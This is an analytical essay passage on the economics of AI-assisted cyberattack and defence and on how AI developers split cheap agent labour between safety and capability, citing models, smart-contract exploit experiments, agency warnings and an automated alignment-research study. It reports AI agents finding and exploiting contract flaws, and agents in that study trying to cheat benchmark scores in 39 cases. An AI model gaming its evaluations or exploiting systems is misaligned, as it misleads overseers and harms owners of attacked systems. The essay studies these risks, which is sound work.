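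Suppose that 7 of the 10 hours in a policy review go into tracing permissions and checking tests, and 3 go into such decisions. If agents take over the 7 hours, the reviewers can approve 33 policies a week instead of 10. Each policy's specification takes 8 hours to write, so the time spent writing specifications rises from 80 hours a week to 264, and much of it has to come from people outside the security team. The finance department could then become the bottleneck. It can save time by answering a question once for many policies, for example by ruling that no automated job may change a ledger line after the month has closed. A program could then check every policy in the company against that rule.

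## Do attackers gain as much as defenders?

Attackers can use the same AI agents that defenders use to find and fix flaws. Cheaper labor therefore makes people safer only if defenders benefit more than attackers do, or benefit sooner.

### Why the two sides differ

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and its developers find and fix 95 of them. If an attacker's tools have a 20 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, the attacker will find at least one 67 percent of the time. The attacker can also see immediately whether an attack works.

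*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter et al., 2025) argues that unreliable AI is more useful to attackers than to defenders. An attacker can rerun a failed attack or move on to another target. A defender whose AI wrongly blocks a program disrupts the business, and a single missed attack can undo the rest of the defense. Defenders also have to test each fix, resolve conflicts with other software and install it everywhere, which takes hospital systems an average of 471 days, according to a figure cited in the paper.

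*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He quoted a maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. An agent can work on a technical problem alone, but a defender who wants to restrict the payment service's refund job has to talk to the finance department first.

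Agents also seem better at attacking than at repairing. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested them on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The best patching score was 22.6 percent on easy cases and 11.1 percent on hard ones, while the top models' scores for exploiting flaws stayed above 25 percent even on hard cases. The scores measure different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but patching scores also fell more steeply as the cases got harder.

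Defenders also have advantages. They have the source code and can search it for flaws before release, when no attacker can reach the program. If the developers in the example fix 99 flaws instead of 95, the attacker's chance of finding a remaining flaw falls from 67 to 20 percent. Defenders can also restrict permissions to limit what a successful attacker gains, or write the program in a language that rules out whole classes of flaws. Large organizations usually have more computing power and expertise than their attackers.

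### How long does it take to fix everything?

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan study when repeated testing and repair will eventually remove every weakness. They had AI systems in mind, where a weakness might be a prompt that gets past a misuse filter, but the mathematics also applies to flaws in ordinary software. They make three assumptions:

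- In each round of testing, the defender has at least a probability ε of finding any given flaw that remains.
- The defender repairs every flaw it finds before the next round.
- Repairs last, so later updates never bring an old flaw back.

A given flaw then survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. If there are N flaws, the chance that any of them survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t. To be sure of having removed them all, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the defender needs no more than

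t = ln(N/δ)/ε

rounds, rounded up. For 1,000 flaws and 99 percent confidence, that is 231 rounds if ε is 5 percent and 24 rounds if it is 50 percent. The formula is slightly cautious, and solving the original bound directly gives 225 and 17.

Better discovery therefore saves a great deal of time, but only if repair keeps up. Majumdar and Chavan show that when repairs sometimes fail, the relevant probability is the chance of both finding and repairing a flaw in the same round:

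| Chance of finding a flaw | Chance of then repairing it | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 231 |
| 50% | 100% | 24 |
| 50% | 10% | 231 |

In the last row, a scanner that is ten times better no longer provides any benefit. A fixed repair capacity has a similar effect. If maintainers can repair five flaws a round, repairing 1,000 flaws will take at least 200 rounds, however good the scanner is. A scanner with a 50 percent chance of finding each flaw would find about 500 in the first round. After five repairs, about 495 would remain on a list that would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

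Defenders finish much sooner when each repair removes many related flaws. Suppose the 1,000 flaws belong to 50 families of 20, and each round the defender finds one flaw at random, which may be one it has already fixed. Fixing all the flaws takes 7,485 rounds on average if the defender repairs them one at a time, and 225 if each repair fixes a whole family. This is another reason to prefer a patch that replaces a dangerous component over one that filters out a few bad inputs.

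These assumptions are hard to meet. If all the defender's tools miss the same kind of flaw, ε is zero for those flaws and the bound no longer applies. Developers also add flaws as they write new code. If they add ten per round, about 200 will remain in the long run when ε is 5 percent, and about 20 when it is 50 percent. The number never settles at zero, so the defender has to keep testing as long as the code changes.

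### When to pay for discovery and when for repair

Majumdar and Chavan then add an attacker who responds to what the defender does. The defender first commits to a level of protection, and the attacker observes it and decides how hard to search. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Both sides race to find a flaw. The defender finds and neutralizes flaws at rate m, and if the attacker wins the race, the defender ends the break-in at rate μ. The attacker searches with productivity r, pays c per unit of effort and gains v for each unit of time inside the system. The attacker gives up if

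mμ ≥ vr/c

and otherwise breaks in with probability 1 − √(mμc/(vr)).

The formula gives a fairly direct answer to the question of who gains from better AI. Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative starting values are 4 for v and 1 for everything else:

| Change | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Attackers search ten times as productively | 84% |
| Both sides search ten times as productively | 50% |
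| The same, and defenders end break-ins twice as fast | 29% |
| The same, and defenders end break-ins four times as fast | 0% |

When AI improves both sides' searching equally, the gains cancel out. Faster recovery from break-ins helps only the defender, so it can give the defender an advantage. But the rate m includes only flaws that the defender has neutralized, so a defender who finds flaws ten times as fast but fixes them no faster gets a result close to the 84 percent row.

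What the defender should buy depends on the prices. Let the defender lose 8 for each unit of time that an attacker is inside. At the starting values, a small increase in the discovery rate is worth 2 per unit and a small increase in the repair rate is worth 6. (Repair here means ending a break-in and closing the hole behind it.) The best choices for some sample prices are:

| Price of discovery | Price of repair | Best choice | Chance of a break-in | Average time compromised |
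|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Neither | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 8 | Discovery | 33% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | Repair | 36% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both | 33% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | Enough of both to deter attack | 0% | 0 |

The defender should buy neither discovery nor repair if both prices exceed what the first unit is worth, even though enough spending could stop the attacks altogether. Break-ins are slightly more common when the defender pays only for repair than when it pays only for discovery, but they end sooner, so the attacker spends about a third less time inside. Repair is therefore more useful when the damage grows with time, as when an intruder slowly copies a database, than when an attacker empties an account in seconds.

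With these numbers, deterrence is worthwhile for the defender if discovery costs 1 or less, or if repair costs 0.25 or less. But the discovery threshold falls in proportion to the attacker's own costs, so if AI halves the cost of searching for both sides, deterrence is no closer to being worthwhile.

### When attackers adapt to the defense

Some defenses also become less effective as attackers learn to get around them. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono models attackers who use AI to strengthen their attacks and to weaken the defense, for instance by evading a detector or overwhelming the people who triage its alerts. The more a firm depends on such defenses, the more an attacker gains by weakening them. Extra defense can therefore lead attackers to spend more at first, though they may spend less once attacks rarely succeed.

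Bono compares how much the first unit of AI does for each side. Let N be the number of places an attacker could get in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Let α and D measure how effective AI is for the attacker and the defender, and let γ, between 0 and 1, measure how much a warning in one place helps to detect attacks in the others. If the security team has a fixed amount of attention to divide among all N places, the ratio is

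R = αN/(D(1 + γ(N − 1)))

and attackers have the advantage when it is above 1. If D is twice α, the ratio is 0.5 for a single place. With ten places and no sharing of warnings, it rises to 5. With γ at 0.5 it is 0.91, and with full sharing it is 0.5 again, as if there were only one place to defend.

Connecting logs from ten systems is largely engineering work, so agents should make it cheaper. Sharing warnings between firms is harder, because each firm receives only part of the benefit. Bono argues that firms therefore share too little and spend too much on private defenses, some of which only divert attackers to somebody else. This is plausible, but Bono argues for it informally rather than deriving it from the model.

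In Guo and colleagues' simpler model, an attack that costs C on a target worth V is profitable only if its chance of success exceeds C/V. For a target worth $10,000, an attack that costs $5,000 has to succeed more than half the time. If AI reduces the cost to $500, any chance above 5 percent is enough. Cheaper labor thus makes many small targets worth attacking, just as it makes many small systems worth protecting.

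Guo and colleagues expect AI to raise the return on attack spending faster than the return on defense at first, so that break-ins become more common even if both sides spend more, and some defenders might give up. They argue that attackers tolerate errors better and have nothing to deploy, but they don't derive the difference in speed from their model. The model also assumes that attackers are certain to take anything left undefended. Under that assumption, a $4,000 defense that cuts the risk of losing a $10,000 target to 30 percent looks worthwhile, because it prevents $7,000 in expected losses. If the risk without it were only 50 percent, it would prevent just $2,000, which is less than it costs.

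The models' predictions differ. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, attackers stop once discovery and repair are good enough. In Bono's, they never stop entirely, because conventional attacks continue even when using AI is no longer profitable, and the level at which attacks settle depends heavily on shared warnings. Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain first, but defenders may overtake them later through automated patching, formal verification and stronger law enforcement.

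The two models disagree partly because they describe different kinds of safeguards. Majumdar and Chavan's model suits patches and tight permissions, because an attacker can't learn to evade the repair once a developer has removed a flaw. Bono's is closer to misuse filters and activity monitors, which attackers can study and adapt to, so defenders may have to spend continually just to keep them effective.

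### What attacks on smart contracts earn

Smart contracts make it possible to put prices on this contest, because a successful attack transfers money directly. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, calculated when it pays to scan them with AI. They assume that a scan costs $3, that one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw, and that attackers and defenders are equally likely to find it first. If the attacker can take V dollars, the expected profit per scan is

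0.001 × V/2 − 3

and the attacker breaks even when V is $6,000. The defender in this calculation is an outside researcher who receives a bounty of 10 percent of V, and so breaks even only at $60,000. If exploitable flaws are ten times rarer, both figures are ten times higher.

Gervais and Zhou conclude that attackers could come to dominate, since the winner of a $100,000 exploit can pay for 33,000 more scans and the winner of a $10,000 bounty for only 3,300. But the tenfold gap comes entirely from the bounty. An owner who would lose the whole amount has the same reason to scan as the attacker, and an owner who scans before release doesn't have to race anyone. By the same arithmetic, the break-even values are:

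| Who scans | Break-even value |
|---|---|
| Attacker | $6,000 |
| Researcher with a 10 percent bounty | $60,000 |
| Owner who bears the full loss, after release | $6,000 |
| The same owner, before release | $3,000 |
| The same owner, before release, with $36 of triage per contract | $39,000 |

The last row uses Contrast Security's assumed price for triaging one finding. It shows how quickly the cost of human review can cancel the owner's advantage. Gervais and Zhou left triage out of their model. Their system avoids most triage by running each attack in a simulation and reporting only the profitable ones, and defenders can use the same test as well as attackers can.

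The externality is harder to remove. A developer who would bear only a tenth of the users' losses breaks even at $60,000 after release, as the researcher does. A larger bounty, or liability for the losses, would lower that figure.

In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic, ran agents in simulation on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. One pass over all of them with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two exploitable contracts, at a cost of $1,738 each. The average exploit would have earned $1,847, for an average profit of $109.

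Two successes are too few to establish a profit rate, but such a thin margin depends heavily on the price of computation. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds over four generations of Claude models, in just under six months. If costs fell by the same proportion, the profit per exploit would rise from $109 to about $1,250. The experiment covered only contracts with at least $1,000 available to trade, and a more selective attacker could waste fewer scans.

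Other people soon found both flaws. A well-meaning stranger rescued the money from one contract while the researchers were arranging to do so. The researchers couldn't reach the developer of the other contract, and an attacker took about $1,000 from it four days after the agent discovered the flaw. Guo and colleagues worry that attackers and defenders will find different flaws because AI searches partly at random. These two cases, like the duplicate reports at curl, suggest that separate searches often find the same flaws.

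Delay makes defenders less likely to find a flaw before attackers exploit it. Gervais and Zhou compared how long their agents took with how long 19 real flaws had existed before someone exploited them. For o3-pro, the strongest model they tested, the chance of demonstrating a flaw before the historical attack was 46.5 percent if it started immediately, 27 percent if it started a day later and 21 percent if it started a week later. Their abstract reports a much steeper fall, from 86–89 percent to 6–21 percent, but the first range does not account for how often the models fail to find the flaw.

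Ordinary companies differ from smart contracts in ways that mostly help defenders. Company source code is often private, and a thief who copies a customer list still has to sell it or demand a ransom. Smart contracts are probably the most profitable targets for attackers.

### What officials reported in late 2026

For most of 2026, the evidence that vulnerabilities had become cheaper to find came mainly from defenders. On November 3, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, while experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

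Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers were combining software designed for authorized security tests with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said they were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, but AI let them work faster, more cheaply, more persistently and on a larger scale.

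These statements can both be true. Attackers can use agents to exploit old weaknesses more often without exploiting more of the new ones, and the share of published vulnerabilities that they exploit has stayed steady. Some attackers may also have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so a count of AI-assisted attacks doesn't show how many more attacks there were in total.

The warnings became stronger in December. On December 1, the NCSC described a step change in AI's offensive capability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no planted flaw. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). In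 November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* had forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast may prove too slow, although being targeted isn't the same as being breached.

So far, attackers seem to have gained mostly by finding neglected systems faster. Agents could also help owners find and update those systems. But many of the weaknesses were known and fixable before agents became cheap, and the systems' owners hadn't fixed them.

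### Does the open-weight lag give defenders time?

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, whereas the developer of a closed model can monitor its users and block attacks. In principle, the lag gives defenders about 200 days to use each new level of capability before it becomes freely available.

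Whether that is enough depends on how fast defenders can repair the flaws they find. If each round of testing and repair in Majumdar and Chavan's model takes a week, the lag allows about 28 rounds. A defender with a 50 percent chance of finding and fixing each flaw per round needs 24 rounds, so it finishes in time. With a 5 percent chance, it needs 231 weeks, more than four years. It would still remove at least three-quarters of the flaws on average before the open models caught up, which is well worth doing, but hundreds could remain.

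Installing the fixes also takes time. A fix for a browser that updates itself can reach most users well within 200 days. A hospital that takes the average 471 days to install a fix will still be exposed for about nine months after open models catch up. For an open-source library, the standard 90 days before disclosure may take up nearly half of the lag, and companies that build the library into their products then have to release their own updates.

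Several things make the lag shorter in practice. Criminals who buy resold access to a closed model don't have to wait for an open one, although the model's developer may detect them and cut them off. The lag also offers no protection against attacks that open models can already carry out, and the weaknesses that the NCSC described in November were all old. A defender has a lead only if it uses the strongest models, so a volunteer project that relies on the same open models as its attackers has none unless someone with better tools scans its code.

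Early access to models like Mythos can give organizations a longer lead over attackers. This helps most if they can also fix the flaws they find, because otherwise their backlog of unfixed flaws will grow during the extra months.

The NCSC's December advice, as KBY Technologies summarizes it, was to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet. Unlike patching, disconnecting an unused server protects it from remote attack through flaws that nobody has found yet. An agent can list every server that a company exposes and check which ones have had no visitors for a year, but somebody still has to confirm that the company can do without them.

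## Do AI developers put cheap labor into safety or into speed?

The companies that build AI agents also use them heavily, and most of the skills that make agents useful for safety also make them useful for speeding up development. An agent that can test a misuse filter can test the code that trains the next model, and one that can monitor a training run for bad behavior can monitor it for crashes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, told 80,000 Hours that much AI safety research looks very similar to ordinary machine-learning research, and that her friends who get large speedups from AI are safety researchers.

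Some work serves both purposes. A model that ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page is safer and easier to sell. But an hour of agent time usually goes to one or the other, so developers still have to choose between them when the price of that time falls.

### Two rivals and one cheaper input

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys a single input and divides it between performance and safety. The input is computing power, but the model suits AI labor too, because an agent's work consists of computation. Performance, p, and safety, s, are

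p = B X_p^β

s = A X_s^α p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of the input that go to performance and safety. A and B measure how productive the input is, and α and β measure how strongly the results respond to more of it. Safety, s, is expressed as odds, so s = 9 means a nine-in-ten chance that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. θ measures the safety tax. Raising performance by 1 percent lowers safety by about θ percent unless the developer does more safety work. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race, and a disaster hurts everyone.

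If a developer uses c times as much of the input for both purposes, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a lower price makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller. They tested this numerically but did not prove it. The threshold makes sense because when θ equals α/β, safety depends only on how a developer divides the input, and the best division no longer depends on the price.

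For example, take two identical developers with α = β = 0.5, and suppose that a disaster would cost each of them as much as winning the race would bring. If we choose A so that each case starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, a tenfold fall in price has these effects:

| Safety tax (θ) | Share of the input used for safety | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from 27% to 19% | Rises from 90% to 93% |
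| 1 | Stays at 31% | Stays at 90% |
| 1.5 | Rises from 36% to 49% | Falls from 90% to 87% |

The share of labor that a developer uses for safety is, alone, a poor guide to how safe the developer is. With the highest tax, each developer does about twelve times as much safety work as before and uses nearly half of its labor for it, but a disaster becomes more likely because each developer also builds a system that performs 2.7 times as well. With the lowest tax, developers become safer even though they use a smaller share of their labor for safety.

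Nobody has measured θ for the most capable systems. It can even be negative, since few people would buy a self-driving car that performs well but isn't safe.

### When customers bear the loss

Cheap labor looks more helpful in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), where an AI developer supplies a model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency loses reputation and money. Either the agency or the developer can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

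In the simplest case, an agency that does its own training collects

k = √(bg/λ)

units of safety data, where b measures the cost of accidents, g how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, and λ the price of a unit of data. Tsoy points out that the accident costs have the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's breach functions. If agents make safety data ten times cheaper, the agency collects 3.2 times as much and its accident costs fall by the same factor.

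Competition gives agencies a further incentive to collect safety data. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, which helps the agency but not the industry as a whole. With five agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each collects about 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximize their combined profit. However, when there are more competitors, each agency is smaller and has less to protect. With ten agencies instead of two, each collects 38 percent less data.

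The AI developer has a weaker incentive because it gains from safety only through the higher fees that agencies will pay. Suppose it can negotiate a subscription fee worth half of what each agency gains, and its general-purpose safety data transfers moderately well to travel bookings. It does only about a quarter of the safety training that would maximize the industry's profit, as long as the agencies also do some of their own. If AI agents cut everyone's costs tenfold, the most profitable amount of safety training for the developer doesn't change, and the agencies do all the extra training.

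Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The results therefore apply best to frequent, visible accidents that customers can blame on somebody.

### When everyone shares the disaster

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies the opposite case, in which a catastrophe at one company would destroy every company's potential gains. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Arriving first improves its odds of winning a commercial prize.

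Slowing down gives safety research more time. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A rule that applied to all the companies would keep slowing them down until V fell to r, the monthly discount rate. A racing company stops much sooner, when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, π is the prize's share of everything they could gain, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. A racing company then accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 under the common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of that difference, and ignoring the danger to rivals accounts for only 0.5.

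In Gan's main scenario, racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 percent. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the parameter κ so that racing would take the assumed 18 months. If the risk while racing is 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent.

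Gan also varies how much safety knowledge companies gain from a month of research, which is one way to represent cheaper safety labor:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the original speed | Risk after companies adjust their speed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% |
| Twice | 32% | 44% |

The companies respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels a quarter to a third of the improvement. Cheap safety labor would still be very valuable. But the table assumes that only safety research becomes more productive, and agents that also speed up capability research would reduce the gain.

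Jensen and colleagues, Tsoy and Gan reach different conclusions partly because they consider different kinds of losses. A travel agency notices bad legal advice and can pay for a fix. But when a loss of control would hurt every company, careful or not, customers can't protect themselves by choosing a better supplier. We should therefore expect developers to use cheap labor first to fix failures that annoy customers, and to need more outside pressure to work on other failures.

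### Subsidies and minimum standards

A subsidy that makes computing power cheaper for every developer has the same effect as any other price fall, so it can make a disaster more likely if the safety tax is high. Jensen and colleagues find that a moderate subsidy for a single developer can also raise the risk, even if that developer is somewhat more careful or productive than its rivals. A very large subsidy for one developer reduces the risk almost to zero, because its rivals can't keep up and it no longer has to rush. That result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that wanted the most powerful system as soon as possible would still hurry. Few governments would also want to leave one company without serious competitors.

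Tsoy considers subsidies for safety work alone. These raise total safety investment if they go to whoever does the last part of the work, which is the agencies if they do their own training and otherwise the AI developer. Such a subsidy would be hard to enforce for agent labor, since a developer could charge capability work to the safety budget.

Minimum safety standards can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it for one use. Suppose revenue equals the product's final level of safety, the two companies split that revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.5.

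Now suppose a regulator bars the specialist from selling any product with a safety level below 0.38. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will still find it worthwhile to raise the product's safety from 0 to 0.38 alone. The developer's profit rises slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.19, and safety falls by about a quarter. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has a similar effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this type has some weak standard that backfires, as long as both companies share the revenue.

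Regulating both companies works much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. Each company would gain if the other invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule.

In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a standard for either the developer or the firms it supplies never reduces total safety investment, though a very strict one may lead firms not to use AI or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues treat costs more simply and leave out competition between firms. A regulator who doesn't know which model is closer to reality can avoid the worst result by setting a standard for the developer as well.

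Standards for safety work may also do little to slow companies down. In Gan's model, when every racing company must raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies take more computing power away from customers and raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent with the same safety share and a common rule on research.

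Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. Each company agreed to have internal safety controls, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. The model can't show how well the audits will work.

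### Will companies keep most AI labor on capabilities?

Cotra observes that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on AI to do more of the safety work as it improves. People disagree about whether the companies will assign enough AI labor to this. Critics point out that the companies already employ thousands of capable humans and have most of their researchers making models more powerful. These critics expect the companies to divide AI labor the same way, since a leading company will probably still have a rival a few months behind and can still say that it can't risk slowing down.

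Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies that the share of labor spent on safety may not have to rise. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them working on safety, and AI later gives it the equivalent of 100,000. If 5 percent of that labor still goes to safety, that is the equivalent of 5,000 researchers instead of 50. The amount of safety work would then grow as systems become more capable and more dangerous.

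But capability research also grows, from 950 researchers to 95,000. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a hundredfold increase in both safety and capability research multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 100^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, the odds improve 3.2-fold if θ is 0.5, and worsen by the same factor if θ is 1.5. Greenblatt accepts that the outcome depends on how hard safety research is compared with capability research.

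He also gives reasons to think that extra labor helps safety more. Capability research needs enormous amounts of computing power, while safety research has mostly been short of people, and some of it is pure theory. In the model, that would make α larger than β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, cheap labor reduces safety only when θ is above 2.

This advantage may not last. Anthropic researchers have written that finding all the concepts inside one of the company's models might take more computing power than training the model did. An AI company might also pay for alignment research only to the extent that misalignment makes its products worse. That would fit Tsoy's model, and the research would not cover failures that customers never see.

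Cotra describes a default in which nearly all AI labor goes into making better AI, and hopes that companies will redirect much of it when AI begins to accelerate its own development. In October 2025, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, the companies presented this redirection as their strategy, but none had "quantitative commitments" about how much labor they would redirect. The 2026 accord didn't change that, since it lets each company divide its computing power as it likes.

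Outside funders could pay for some of the work instead. Cotra, then an adviser to the foundation Open Philanthropy, said that more than 80 percent of its grant money went to salaries and that in a few years most of the money might buy AI labor. That would increase safety research without any company changing its priorities, if the funders had access to good enough models.

### Automated alignment researchers

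The best evidence that AI labor can do alignment research comes from a study at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, helping with harmful requests and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. Another model checked the code for rule-breaking, and the agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's scores and code. They weren't allowed to copy behavior from a stronger model or train on benchmark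 data.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an alternative version of the paper, reports that the best methods closed 96 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), 82 percent for deception, 67 percent for jailbreaks, 41 percent for power seeking and 26 percent for sycophancy.

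For all ten problems, the best methods also beat the original models on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in almost every comparison they did better in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behavior in another. When agents could optimize only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so having several different tests for each problem seems to matter a great deal.

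The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the graphics processors. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

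The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could try about 150 methods per problem and keep the best, while the humans had to submit an idea without testing it. For three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved safety and passed the checks on the model's general abilities.

Those checks were loose, and the online version by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence of a safety tax. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was statistically clear, but drops in all ten runs are unlikely to be chance. A company might not accept that loss in a product.

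In a trial closer to what a developer might do, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised that version's alignment score to 65 percent with only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that measured its success.

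Chen and colleagues argue that this work was relatively safe to automate because benchmarks, rather than people's opinions, determined whether a method worked. Nobody had to judge the 1,601 proposed methods by hand. The agents tried to cheat in 39 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but none of those became a reported result. People's work shifted from inventing methods to defining success, which meant choosing the benchmarks and inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate.

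### Safety research that no benchmark can score

Many important questions in alignment have no such benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute focus on tasks that have no clear criteria and where people's judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that automating these tasks could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

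One such task is deciding what a test result means. Developers can't give a powerful model the chance to seize control just to see whether it would. They have to run substitute tests, such as honesty evaluations or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real danger. Agents can run many more of these tests, but somebody still has to make that judgment.

Another difficulty is combining the evidence. Several tests that all find a model safe are much weaker evidence if they share a mistaken assumption, just as an extra AI reviewer adds little if it has the same blind spot as the others. Agents with the same training may produce a thousand studies that share such an assumption, and the number of studies would make the assumption harder to notice.

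Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some may be errors that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being evaluated that it is in a test.

Human research contains errors too, but scientists usually correct them when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment researchers can't rely on this when the failed experiment would be the release of a dangerous system. Their reply is convincing for the final decision to release a very powerful model, but less convincing for the many failures that appear first in weaker models, where developers can safely learn from mistakes.

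The argument also implies that cheap labor favors speed, because capability researchers can usually train a model, score it and try again, and agents do this kind of work well. Chen and colleagues share this concern. They expect that harder alignment failures may appear only in tasks lasting days, which could make alignment improve more slowly than capability. Even within safety, companies are likely to make the most progress on failures that already have benchmarks, because an agent can optimize only for a test that someone has thought of.

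### What developers did in 2026

Outsiders can't easily tell how developers divide their labor. Gan assumed the 5 percent safety share rather than taking it from a company's disclosures. Audited figures for staff, computing power and agent use would help, but companies would first have to agree on what counts as safety. For example, they could truthfully classify the prevention of malicious hidden instructions as safety work or as something else. A company could also double its safety share and still become more dangerous, as the example with two rivals shows.

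Delays are easier to observe. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic thus accepted a commercial cost to improve safeguards that cheap labor had not yet made good enough.

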